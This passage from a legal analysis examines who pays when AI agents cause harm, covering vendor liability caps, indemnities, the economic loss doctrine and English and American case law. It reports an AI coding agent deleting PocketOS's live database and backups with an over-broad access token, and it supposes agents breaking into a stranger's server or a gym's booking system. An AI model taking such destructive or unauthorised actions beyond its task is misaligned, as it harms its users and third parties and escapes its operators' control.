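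Anthropic's business terms exclude consequential and indirect damages, including lost profits, revenue, contracts, goodwill and data. OpenAI's business terms also exclude both types of damages, and mention lost profits but not lost data. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary on a site that tracks companies' terms, indicates that the version dated 1 January 2026 kept both the exclusion and the cap. OpenAI's terms for individuals in the United States exclude both lost profits and lost data, according to the clause ConductAtlas reproduces.

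| Terms | Cap on the vendor's liability | Most a customer could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | $24,000 at $2,000 a month |
| OpenAI, business | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event | $24,000 at $2,000 a month |
| Anthropic, consumer | The greater of 6 months' payments and $100 | $120 at $20 a month |
| OpenAI, consumer | The greater of 12 months' payments and $100 | $240 at $20 a month |

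The business caps are mutual, so they also protect the customer if it damages the vendor. OpenAI's cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Anthropic's business terms contain no such exception, only the general words "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law". Anthropic's consumer terms exclude even direct damages and also set a cap. The cap has no effect if the exclusion is valid, so it seems to be there in case a court strikes the exclusion out.

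### The booking database

Suppose $240,000 of the hotel's $300,000 loss is profit on bookings it missed while the system was down, and the other $60,000 is what it paid specialists to rebuild the records. Suppose also that the vendor's terms match Anthropic's business terms and a year's fees are $24,000.

The vendor would first argue that the lost bookings are consequential damages. It would probably win under California law, which governs Anthropic's contracts with American businesses. In *Lewis Jorge Construction v. Pomona* (2004), California's highest court held that the profits a builder lost on other, future projects were not direct damages for the broken contract. The hotel's profits likewise come from its dealings with guests rather than from its contract with the vendor, and the terms explicitly list lost profits and revenue.

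That leaves the $60,000 for rebuilding the records. The cap reduces it to $24,000, so the hotel bears at least $276,000 of the loss, or 92%. The vendor may argue that it owes nothing, since the terms also list lost data among the excluded losses. The hotel would answer that, because of the word "including", the exclusion covers data losses only if they are consequential, and that the cost of restoring deleted records is a direct loss. I expect many judges would find that persuasive. Courts also often resolve ambiguous wording against the party that wrote it, but Anthropic's terms try to prevent this by treating neither side as the drafter.

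If the hotel had kept a good backup and spent only $10,000 on restoring it, it could claim $10,000 at most, because the cap is only an upper limit. If a court counted the lost bookings as direct loss, the hotel would have $300,000 of recoverable damage but still receive $24,000. English judges are more likely to take that view, because they have traditionally read "consequential loss" narrowly. With a cap this low, whether lost bookings count as direct loss matters mainly if the hotel can first get rid of the cap.

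Larger customers often negotiate a higher liability limit for particular risks, such as several years' fees for lost or leaked data. A small hotel that signs up online has no one to negotiate with.

### Indemnities and arbitration

An indemnity is a promise to cover what someone else has to pay when an outsider sues them. Anthropic and OpenAI both indemnify business customers against claims that their services infringe intellectual property rights, such as copyright. Neither promise covers claims that an agent broke into a server or deleted a stranger's files.

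The customer's promises to the vendor are wider. OpenAI's business customers must cover claims related to their content, any application they build on its services, or any use that breaches the agreement. Anthropic's business customers must cover claims over the data they supply or over use that violates its policies.

Suppose the hotel's vendor built the agent on an OpenAI model, and the stranger whose server the agent entered wins $150,000 from OpenAI. The vendor would have to reimburse OpenAI in full, because the agent is the vendor's application and the liability cap does not apply to indemnities. If the vendor suffered the loss itself, it could normally recover no more than it had paid OpenAI in a year.

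Under Anthropic's terms, the outcome of the same claim would depend on whether a break-in that nobody requested counts as the customer's "use" of the service. Under the tool view, it probably does. The customer could reply that it never directed the break-in, and that it doesn't have to indemnify Anthropic to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the law or the contract.

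Anthropic's consumer terms go further, requiring users to cover claims and legal fees arising from their use of the service or from the service's actions. A person whose agent hacks a gym's booking system to get a place in a class could owe money to the gym and, unless consumer law invalidates the clause, to Anthropic as well.

Both companies also require business customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Anthropic requires 45 days of informal discussion first, and then a single arbitrator hears the case in San Francisco, or in Dublin if the customer is in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area. Anthropic's customers also give up the right to join a class action. In American disputes each side normally pays its own lawyers, so the hotel could win $24,000 and spend most of it on legal fees. Arbitrators' decisions are usually private and bind only the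 parties, which may be one reason so few disputes about AI agents have set a precedent.

### PocketOS

PocketOS, an American start-up that makes reservation and payment software for car-rental firms, lost its live database to a coding agent in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the database and its attached backups with a single command. Some of the company's customers cannot run their businesses without its software.

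MITSMR Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* describes how products from three companies were involved. The agent was Cursor, a coding product running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the data. AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April and reports that the agent was working on a task in a test copy of the system. It used an access token, a code that works like a password, with far broader permissions than the task needed.

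Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and its customers started a weekend without recent reservations and sign-ups. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but by 27 April it had done so, apparently in full, from off-site disaster backups. It also extended its policy of delaying deletions for 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

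Unless PocketOS connected Cursor to its own Anthropic account, Anthropic's customer was Cursor, and PocketOS had no contract with Anthropic, which made the model. PocketOS's contract claims would have been against Cursor and Railway. After the recovery, its remaining losses were a few days of disruption, staff time and damaged goodwill. Terms like Anthropic's would exclude liability for lost revenue and goodwill and cap liability for the rest at a year's fees.

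Both suppliers could also have pointed to PocketOS's own part in the accident, since the agent had found a token with blanket access. PocketOS could have answered that a hosting company should not let one command erase a database and its backups. That complaint is reasonable, but winning on it would not have raised the cap. If Railway had kept no off-site copies, PocketOS would have permanently lost three months of records, and the same limits would have applied.

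### M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline

American courts have long enforced such caps against businesses, even after serious software failures. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corp.* (2000), a construction company used Timberline's program to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program repeatedly showed an error message on the day of the bid, but the company used the program's figures anyway. It won the job and then found that its bid was $1.95 million too low.

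Mortenson sued for breach of warranty. Timberline relied on the software's licence, which excluded consequential damages and limited liability to the licence fee. Mortenson had signed a purchase order that did not contain those terms, and it denied ever seeing them. The terms were printed on the disk pouches and inside the manuals, and the program's startup screen referred to the licence.

Washington's highest court held that Mortenson had accepted the licence by installing and using the software, whether or not anyone had read it. The court also held that the limit was not unconscionable, because Mortenson was an experienced business and such terms were common in the software trade. Mortenson lost even though an internal Timberline memo had recorded the bug months before the bid and the company had sent a newer version to some customers who complained.

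A business whose AI purchasing agent miscalculates a bid today would be in much the same position as Mortenson, and probably a worse one. It is likely to have clicked "I agree" on a page that displayed the terms, and the terms will have warned it about errors. Mortenson could at least argue that it had bought software to do calculations and was entitled to correct results.

### When a court will not enforce the limits

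A customer can still avoid a liability cap if it had no reasonable notice of the terms or never agreed to them. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to hold users to a licence because they could download the software without scrolling down to the link to its terms. Vendors now make customers tick a box to accept the terms, so this argument succeeds mostly when a website is carelessly designed.

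Unconscionability is harder for a business to prove. The Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind American sales law, allows a seller to exclude consequential damages unless doing so is unconscionable. It presumes that the exclusion is unconscionable for personal injury from consumer goods, but not for commercial loss. Courts sometimes apply these rules to software by analogy.

Business customers occasionally defeat a vendor's terms in court. In *A & M Produce v. FMC* (1982), a farming company bought a tomato-sorting machine that could not handle its crop. A California appeals court refused to enforce the disclaimer and the exclusion on the back of the seller's form, because the company had no real power to negotiate and only the seller could judge whether the machine would do the job. A customer could make the same point about an AI agent, because the vendor has test results that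 the customer has not seen. The vendor would answer that it warned the customer that the agent makes mistakes, which the seller of the tomato machine had not done.

Customers have a better chance of overcoming these terms when the vendor's misconduct is serious. California's Civil Code forbids contracts that exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's highest court applied this rule to clauses that only limit damages, though it left parties free to limit liability for an ordinary breach of contract. California courts also generally refuse to enforce releases from liability for future gross negligence, an extreme departure from ordinary care.

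One deletion would not prove gross negligence. The case would be much stronger if the vendor had received dozens of reports of its agent deleting databases and had kept selling it without a warning or a fix. OpenAI's contract with business customers includes this exception, so if the hotel proved gross negligence, neither the exclusion nor the cap would apply, and it could claim the full $300,000.

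### The reasonableness test in Britain

English law gives business customers a more general defence. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, nobody can use a contract to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. A business that contracts on its own standard terms can limit its liability for other losses only if it proves that the limit is reasonable. A court considers the parties' bargaining power and, for a cap, the supplier's resources and whether the supplier could have insured against the loss.

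In *St Albans City Council v International Computers Ltd*, the courts applied the test to a loss much like Mortenson's. A supplier's software overstated the number of local taxpayers, so the council set its tax too low and lost about £1.3 million. The contract capped damages at £100,000. The High Court held in 1994 that the cap was unreasonable, partly because the supplier was a large company with £50 million of insurance. The Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in 1996 but reduced the damages.

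Courts give large businesses less help. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal enforced a cap of about £104,600 against a claim for £5.5 million, because two experienced companies had negotiated the contract. The hotel's position looks closer to the council's, because the hotel accepted standard terms online and a model developer or large vendor can insure against lost databases more easily than a single hotel can.

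The hotel might never get to make this argument, because Anthropic contracts with British businesses through its Irish company and under Irish law, which has no equally broad test for contracts between businesses. The 1977 Act overrides a choice of foreign law if the supplier imposed it wholly or mainly to evade the Act, but an Irish company can easily explain why it chose Irish law.

Consumers keep their protection despite a clause like that. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an unfair term does not bind a consumer, even if the contract chooses foreign law, as long as the contract has a close connection with the United Kingdom. A business that provides a service to a consumer cannot exclude its duty of reasonable care, or limit its liability for breach of that duty to less than the price. The Act also requires a trader to repair or pay for damage that its digital content does to a consumer's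 device or files, if reasonable care would have prevented it. This rule may well cover an agent that deletes a consumer's photographs.

OpenAI's separate *Europe Terms of Use* cover residents of the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. ConductAtlas' *Business Use Addendum* page describes the liability cap in those terms as applying to commercial and business users. The $100 minimum in the American terms therefore appears not to apply to an ordinary consumer in London or Paris.

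### Why outsiders are not bound

Because of privity, the $24,000 cap does not limit the stranger's claim for the $150,000 repair bill. It also does not limit claims by guests who arrive to find their reservations gone. Their contract is with the hotel, which cannot invoke the cap in its vendor contract against them.

Contracts can protect outsiders, however. Anthropic's consumer terms name the company's suppliers as intended beneficiaries of its disclaimers and liability limits. A user who sued a supplier could therefore face the same liability cap, even though the user's contract is only with Anthropic.

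The terms also affect who bears the loss after the stranger has been paid. If the stranger recovers $150,000 from the hotel, the hotel may try to recover that money from the vendor, but the cap limits its claim because the claim arises from the vendor's service. If the stranger instead recovers from the vendor, the vendor may have an indemnity from the hotel. Either way, the hotel can end up bearing much of the $150,000. The stranger's choice of defendant then matters mostly if one of them cannot pay.

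### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic has described the same risks to investors. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for its first public sale of shares. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages list risks to the business. Anthropic warns in the filing that as AI systems gain autonomy, they could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

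Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that Anthropic told investors it could face large and unpredictable legal claims if its agents cause harm while acting for users. Anthropic also said it was uncertain who would be responsible and how far its contracts would protect it. The consumer terms, however, make the customer responsible for every action.

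Anthropic's terms and its filing are consistent. The terms set out the position it wants a court to accept, and in the filing it admits that a court may not. Investors can sue over a registration statement that omits a serious risk, so the lawyers who write it have good reason to include every plausible risk, while those who write customer terms have good reason to disclaim as much as they can. However strong the terms were, a careful lawyer would still have to mention claims by strangers and customers, because strangers never agreed to the terms and some customers will persuade a court to strike out a liability cap.

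A claimant could try to use the filing to help show that Anthropic anticipated harm from agents acting without human intervention, since American courts generally admit a company's own statements against it. The filing would be much weaker evidence that Anthropic should have anticipated a particular accident, such as a coding agent finding an access token and deleting a car-rental database, because the warning is so broad that it covers almost anything an agent might do.

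## When negligence law refuses claims for financial loss

The hotel lost $300,000 when the agent deleted its booking database, but it can recover at most $24,000 under its contract with the vendor. Its lawyers will look for a claim outside the contract, most obviously negligence. Many American courts would dismiss that claim without deciding whether the vendor was careless, though it may well have been if its agent could delete a live database without asking anyone.

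They would rely on the economic loss doctrine, a group of rules that bar most negligence claims for pure economic loss. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. If a lorry crashes into a shop, the repair bill and the profits lost during repairs follow from damage to the shop, so the owner can claim them. If the lorry only blocks the road and customers stay away, the lost profits are pure economic loss.

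Courts use the same name for three rules, which this section calls the contract rule, the product rule and the stranger rule. The rules have different justifications, and a claimant who escapes one may still be barred by another.

### The contract rule

A customer whose only loss is financial can usually sue only for breach of contract, not for negligence over the same dealings. California's highest court applied this rule in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022). A borrower who lost his home claimed that his bank had carelessly handled his request to change the terms of his loans. The court rejected the claim because the dispute arose from the loan contract, and negligence law did not add a duty to process the request carefully.

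The usual justification is that the parties have already divided the risk by contract. A vendor that charges $2,000 a month and limits its liability to a year's fees has set its price with that limit in mind. If customers could treat every broken promise as negligence, vendors could not rely on the terms they had agreed to.

That reasoning fits a contract negotiated by two companies' lawyers better than standard terms that a hotel accepted by ticking a box. Courts generally still apply the rule to them, and leave complaints about unfair terms to the law on unconscionable contracts.

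### The product rule

In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the turbines on four oil tankers had malfunctioned, and the companies that had chartered the ships sued the turbines' maker for repair costs and lost income. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer has no duty in tort to prevent a product sold commercially from damaging itself.

The court in *East River* reasoned that a buyer in this position has not received what it paid for, a complaint that warranties exist to settle. A commercial buyer can also insure against a breakdown or pay more for a better guarantee. The judges feared that if tort law covered such losses as well, "contract law would drown in a sea of tort". *East River* was a maritime case and does not bind state courts, but most states follow it for commercial products.

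If the hotel's agent stopped working or scrambled its own settings, the product rule would limit the hotel to claims under its contract. The booking database is different because the hotel filled it with its own records. In *Saratoga Fishing v. Martinac* (1997), a fishing boat caught fire and sank because of a defect. The Supreme Court let the owner claim in tort for a skiff and a net that an earlier owner had added, but not for the fishing boat itself. By the same reasoning, the hotel's records are separate from the software it bought, if records count as property.

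### The stranger rule

Under *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), people who have no contract with the defendant generally cannot recover money they lost only because the defendant damaged someone else's property. A dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, which kept the ship out of use for about two extra weeks. The company that had hired the ship sued the dock for the lost time. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected the claim because the dock had damaged the owner's property, and the company had lost money only through its contract with the owner.

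Judges who defend the rule worry mainly about the number of possible claimants. In 1980 two ships collided near New Orleans and spilled a toxic chemical, and the authorities closed the waterway. Marinas, seafood businesses and shipping companies sued. In *Louisiana v. M/V Testbank* (1985), a federal appeals court rejected claims from businesses that had suffered no physical damage, except those of commercial fishermen, which the trial judge had allowed. The majority saw no other clear way to limit who could sue.

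Critics answer that the rule lets careless people avoid paying for losses they could easily predict. New Jersey's highest court agreed in *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985). A chemical leak at a freight yard forced an airline to leave its terminal at Newark airport for twelve hours. The court let the airline sue because the railway had reason to know that this particular business would lose money if the yard had an accident.

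The stranger rule also affects guests who lost their reservations and paid more to stay elsewhere. If they sue the vendor, they are in the same position as the company that hired the steamship.

### Exceptions, and differences between states

The most general exception applies when the defendant owed the claimant a duty independent of the contract. Lawyers and accountants, for instance, owe their clients professional duties, so a client can usually sue for negligence even when the only loss is money. In *Eastwood v. Horse Harbor Foundation* (2010), Washington's highest court made this the whole test, and judges there now ask only whether a tort duty exists apart from the contract.

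A claimant who has no contract with the defendant may still be able to sue if the two have a special relationship. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a contractor hired by a county took too long to renovate an airport building, and a restaurant renting space there lost business. California's highest court let the restaurant sue the contractor, partly because the work was meant to affect the restaurant. In 2019 the same court refused claims by businesses near a huge gas leak, since the gas company had not been doing anything for them in particular.

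The doctrine usually doesn't bar fraud claims either. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier changed how it made a helicopter part and issued certificates falsely stating that the part met the agreed specification. The California court allowed a fraud claim alongside the contract claim. An AI vendor that knowingly gave customers false test results would face the same kind of claim.

Legislators can also create a claim for financial loss. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the statute in Amazon's case against Perplexity, lets some victims sue if intruders cost them at least $5,000 in a year. But it requires intentional access and expressly rules out lawsuits over negligent software design, so it gives little help against a vendor that was merely careless.

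In *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), Florida's highest court limited the economic loss rule to defective products, so the contract rule no longer exists there under that name. One judge in the majority added that ordinary contract principles still require a tort claim to be independent of the contract. A hotel in Miami may therefore have only a slightly better chance than one in San Francisco.

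### Delta v. CrowdStrike

The largest current test of the contract rule in software involves an ordinary program rather than an AI agent, but the dispute is similar to the hotel's. On 19 July 2024, an update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed more than eight million Windows computers around the world, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand and cancelled about 7,000 flights. It put its loss at more than $500 million. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on its old systems and its refusal of help.

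The companies' June 2022 contract limited CrowdStrike's liability and excluded indirect and consequential damages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, so Delta needed claims that those terms did not govern. Several of the nine counts in the complaint that Delta Air Lines (2024) filed in a Georgia court correspond to known exceptions: fraud, gross negligence, computer trespass and breach of a consumer statute. CrowdStrike asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Georgia's economic loss rule "specifically precludes" recovering these losses in tort, NBC Philadelphia reported.

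On 16 May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe accepted the economic loss rule and found Delta's general arguments against it unpersuasive. She wrote that both companies were "successful, sophisticated business entities" and could have agreed to avoid the rule. Delta had already withdrawn its product liability and consumer claims.

The judge nevertheless let the computer trespass claim proceed. Delta had chosen not to receive automatic updates, and it alleged that CrowdStrike knowingly installed this one anyway. CrowdStrike replied that the contract authorised it to enter and update Delta's systems. According to ch-aviation, the judge gave weight to Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike had secretly changed how it delivered updates to avoid regulators' scrutiny. Georgia's statute forbids anyone to interfere with another's computer without authority, whether or not the two parties have a contract,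 so the claim fits the exception for independent duties.

The gross negligence claim also survived, which is harder to reconcile with the economic loss rule. CrowdStrike sent updates to Delta only because Delta had bought the service, so any duty to test them seems to come from the contract. Delta alleged that CrowdStrike barely tested the update and released it everywhere at once instead of in stages. The judge noted that CrowdStrike's president had said the company did something "horribly wrong". Georgia's standard for dismissal may explain part of the result, because a judge must let a claim proceed unless it is certain to fail.

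The judge appears to have kept a narrower version of the fraud claim, about a promise not to create an unauthorised "back door" into Delta's computers, though Transportation Today reports that she dismissed the fraud claim outright. She rejected any claim that CrowdStrike had tricked Delta into signing the 2022 contract.

None of this has yet made CrowdStrike pay anything. Its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the contract to limit any award to single-digit millions of dollars, according to *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost. Delta's best answer is that Georgia courts generally do not let a contract excuse gross negligence, but Delta must first prove that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

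The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that the companies had until autumn 2026 to finish exchanging evidence and that no other customer had sued CrowdStrike for damages. CrowdStrike (2026) told investors in its report for the quarter to 30 April that the exchange was still under way. No trial, settlement or further ruling on the claims appears to have followed by early December 2026.

Passengers did worse than Delta when they sued CrowdStrike for negligence to recover the cost of new flights, hotel rooms and missed work. A federal judge in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 because a federal statute deregulating airlines overrides such claims, as Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) explains. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026. Even without the statute, the stranger rule would have been an obstacle in many states,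 because the passengers were strangers to CrowdStrike with purely financial losses.

A customer of an AI vendor could try Delta's trespass argument if an agent entered a system that the customer had closed to it, but the claim would be harder to win. CrowdStrike's staff decided to send the update, whereas nobody at the vendor decides what an agent will do on a particular night, so the customer may be unable to show that anyone acted knowingly. A court could also treat the agent as the customer's own tool, as the Ninth Circuit did with Perplexity's shopping assistant. The hotel would then have entered its own database, which is not trespass.

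### Singh v. Illusory Systems

The contract rule applies to smaller users too. In *Singh v. Illusory Systems*, a user sued the developer of the Nomad Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, for failing to protect it from hackers, who took $186 million. The case appears in Variant's *Liability Considerations for Agent Developers in Crypto* (2025), an article from a venture capital firm that invests in such developers.

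The court dismissed the negligence claim because the loss was economic and a contract, the website's terms of use, covered the subject. Those terms stated that people used the bridge at their "sole risk" and could not recover for security breaches or hacks by outsiders, so the user had no remedy under the contract either.

Variant advises developers of AI agents to get users to accept similar terms, but some agents make this difficult. An agent that answers posts on someone else's social network has no checkout page where users can tick a box. It could post a link and ask the user to agree before it starts work. If it does not, the request and the service may still form a contract between the user and the developer, but without a liability cap or disclaimer. The contract rule might then bar the user's negligence claim while leaving the developer exposed to the full loss if it broke a promise.

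### The English rule

English law has no general duty to avoid causing pure economic loss, and *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973) shows which losses can be recovered. Contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a factory while metal was melting in its furnace. The factory recovered £368 for the damaged metal and £400 for the lost profit on it, but nothing for the £1,767 of profit on four more batches it could have melted with the power on. *Murphy v Brentwood* (1990) leads to much the same result as *East River* for defective products and buildings.

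The main exception comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency asked a bank whether a client was creditworthy and received a favourable answer. The client then went out of business, and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords held that someone who takes on responsibility for a statement can owe a duty of care to a person who relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost the case because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

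In *Henderson v Merrett* (1994), the House of Lords extended the idea to services and allowed claimants to sue in negligence even if they also had a contract. England therefore has no strict equivalent of the American contract rule. But a contract can still weaken or defeat a negligence claim by limiting liability or showing that the supplier never accepted responsibility.

The UKJT applied these principles to AI in its draft statement. According to *Can AI be sued?*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Bristows, liability for economic harm generally depends on a special relationship in which one side has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. The taskforce expected successful claims to involve either professionals who use AI carelessly or false statements made by chatbots and other AI. An accountant who files wrong figures produced by an AI would owe the client a duty, because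 the accountant agreed to do the work.

A model developer has usually done nothing comparable for the hotel. It has never dealt with the hotel, and its published warnings about errors have much the same effect as the bank's disclaimer in *Hedley Byrne*. So in England, the hotel's best chance against the developer is to show that the deletion damaged its property.

### Is a deleted database damaged property?

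If the booking database is the hotel's property, deleting it is property damage, so the loss is not purely economic. The hotel could then claim the $60,000 it spent on rebuilding the records. It could probably also claim the $240,000 of missed bookings, since that loss follows from the damage, as the lost profit on the ruined metal did in *Spartan Steel*.

American courts disagree about whether data is property, and most of the rulings come from neighbouring areas of law:

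- In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court held that a person can sue someone who wrongfully takes his electronic records, as he could over paper files.
- In *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeals court held that a database lost through human error was not a "direct physical loss" under an insurance policy.
- In *Transport Corporation of America v. IBM* (1994), a trucking company lost data when a disk drive failed. A federal appeals court rejected its tort claims because the loss was economic.

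The IBM case is closest to the hotel's, and it favours the vendor. But *Saratoga*, decided later, strengthens the argument that records added by the customer are separate from the product. The New York case concerned a deliberate taking, and the California judges were interpreting the word "physical" in an insurance policy, so neither case decides whether a careless deletion damages property.

English law is also unsettled. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that the right to keep someone's goods until they pay a bill does not extend to an electronic database, because nobody can possess a database in the way that right requires. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that a digital thing can be property without fitting the traditional categories, but leaves judges to decide which things qualify. Cryptocurrency is the obvious candidate. Ordinary files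 are a weaker one because anybody can copy them and many people can use the same information at once.

The hotel could avoid the debate by arguing that a deletion physically changes the disk. In *R v Whiteley* (1991), the English Court of Appeal accepted this reasoning when it upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage. But the argument works only if the disk belongs to the hotel. If the database was on a cloud company's machine, the agent changed that company's disk, and the hotel lost money through its storage contract, which is close to the situation in *Robins*. It seems odd that a hotel with a server in its basement should have a better claim than one that rents space online, and a judge might treat this as a reason to recognise the data itself as property.

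A hotel that wins this point may still gain little against its own vendor, because the $24,000 cap also covers negligence. The model developer has no cap on its liability unless the vendor's terms extend the vendor's cap to suppliers.

| Hotel's claim for $300,000 | If the data is its property | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Against the vendor | Negligence claim allowed in many states, but capped at $24,000 | Contract claim only, capped at $24,000 |
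| Against the model developer | Negligence claim allowed, with no cap | Barred in most states |

Some states would bar the claim against the vendor even if the data is property. In *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992), Michigan's highest court refused farmers' tort claims over a faulty milking system that had harmed their cows, because buyers and sellers of milking machines can foresee that kind of loss and deal with it in the contract. A vendor could make the same argument about an agent with access to a database. In every state, the hotel would still have to prove the defendant was careless.

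The stranger whose server the agent broke into has a simpler case, at least if he owns the server. If the agent destroyed files or left the machine unusable, he can argue that he spent the $150,000 repairing damage to his property. If the agent only read his files, and he paid consultants $150,000 to confirm that it had done nothing worse, the cost looks much more like pure economic loss.

### Agents that hire other agents

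Variant expects more negligence claims to succeed as agents begin to hire one another. In its example, a user sends cryptocurrency to a personal agent and asks it to profit from price differences between exchanges. The personal agent cannot do this, so it passes the money to a specialist agent from another developer. The specialist misreads the code of a new exchange and sends the money where nobody can retrieve it. Variant argues that longer chains make the contractual link between the user and the developer at fault more distant, and a negligence claim more likely to survive.

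This would be right if the contract rule were the only obstacle, but most states also limit claims for financial loss by strangers, including users without a contract. Variant itself accepts that many courts may dismiss the case merely because the harm is economic. The user might reply that she lost the coins themselves, which were her property, and this is a better argument than any she could make about lost profits. But the court in *Singh* applied the limit even though hackers had taken the coins.

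Courts have dealt with similar chains in payment-card cases, where hackers steal card numbers from a shop or payment processor and the banks that issued the cards must replace them and refund fraudulent purchases. In *Lone Star National Bank v. Heartland* (2013), a federal appeals court applying New Jersey law let banks sue a processor with which they had no direct contract, because the processor knew exactly which banks would lose money. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), another appeals court rejected a similar claim against a grocery chain under Illinois and Missouri law. The banks and the grocer had all joined card networks whose rules already provided for such losses, and the court would not add a tort claim.

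Agents that meet on a marketplace or payment platform may be in the same position as the banks in the grocery case. Each developer accepts the platform's rules, and a court could find that those rules settle who bears a loss, even between companies that never dealt with each other. Agents that find each other on the open internet and bargain in ordinary English share no such rules.

The tool view may also remove some of the gaps. If the personal agent is the user's instrument, its request to the specialist is the user's request, so the user has a contract with the specialist's developer. The contract rule would then apply, along with any terms the personal agent accepted. A gap remains if the personal agent's developer hired the specialist on its own account, as a builder hires a subcontractor.

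English judges have been reluctant to let claimants bypass a subcontractor and sue its supplier. In *Simaan v Pilkington* (1988), a glass maker supplied panels of the wrong colour to a subcontractor for a building in Abu Dhabi. The main contractor lost money and sued the glass maker. The Court of Appeal refused the claim because the glass maker had accepted responsibility only to its own customer.

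*Henderson v Merrett* is the better precedent for the cryptocurrency user. Some of the claimants were investors in the Lloyd's insurance market who had contracts with only one set of agents, which had delegated the underwriting to another. The House of Lords held that the underwriting agents also owed those investors a duty of care, because they had taken on the management of the investors' affairs. Lord Goff, who gave the leading speech, called the arrangement unusual and did not expect the same result in an ordinary chain of building contracts.

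A developer that advertises a specialist agent as able to trade other people's money looks more like those underwriting agents, while one whose agent converts file formats for thousands of unknown programs looks more like the glass maker. The trading developer can reduce its exposure by having its agent send terms to any agent that asks for its services and refuse to start until that agent accepts them, though the terms bind the user only if the other agent was acting for her.

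## When carelessness makes a deployer or developer pay

The stranger in the hotel case spent $150,000 repairing a server that the hotel's agent had entered without permission. If he owned the server and the agent damaged it, the bar on claims for pure economic loss does not apply. He signed nothing, so no liability cap limits his claim, but he still has to prove that somebody was careless.

In a negligence claim, a court asks what a reasonable company would have done when training the model, testing the product, choosing the agent's permissions, setting its task and monitoring its work. Because the court judges the people and companies behind the agent rather than the agent itself, the claim fails if they all took proper care, even if the agent did something appalling.

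The stranger could sue the hotel, the vendor that built the agent, or the developer of the model inside it. To succeed in negligence against any of them, he must prove that it owed him a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care (breach), and that the breach caused him a foreseeable kind of loss. Lawyers call an unforeseeable kind of loss too remote.

### Whether anyone owes the stranger a duty

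In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held the police liable after officers arresting a suspected drug dealer in a busy street knocked over an elderly passer-by. People ordinarily owe a duty not to injure others by their own acts, so judges need not decide in each case whether a duty would be fair. The same generally applies to property damage. American courts start from a similar position. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm normally owes a duty of reasonable care.

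Courts are much less willing to make one person pay for failing to control another. *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970) is a well-known exception. Officers supervising seven boys from a young offenders' institution on an island in Poole Harbour went to bed, and the boys took one yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe the second yacht's owners a duty of care, because the officers had custody of the boys and it was obvious how the boys would try to escape.

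The stranger may not need to compare an agent that slips out of a company's control with the boys in *Dorset Yacht*. That case was difficult because the boys were people who made their own decisions. Under the tool view, a hotel that sends out an agent is acting itself, like a driver who parks on a hill without the handbrake, so the ordinary duty applies.

The IMDA group was more doubtful, partly because Singapore's courts ask in every negligence case whether the two sides had a close enough relationship, known as proximity. IMDA reports that members generally agreed damage to outsiders was foreseeable. But the company best placed to stop an agent may have no particular connection with the people the agent harms, and a duty to all of them would be a duty to the whole world. Members replied that companies sell agents for large-scale use and already issue security fixes to protect people they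 have never met, and that a company that controls where and how an agent works ought to have its possible victims in mind.

A car maker owes a duty of care to every pedestrian, so a duty to everyone is less alarming than it sounds when the damage is physical.

### The price of an approval step

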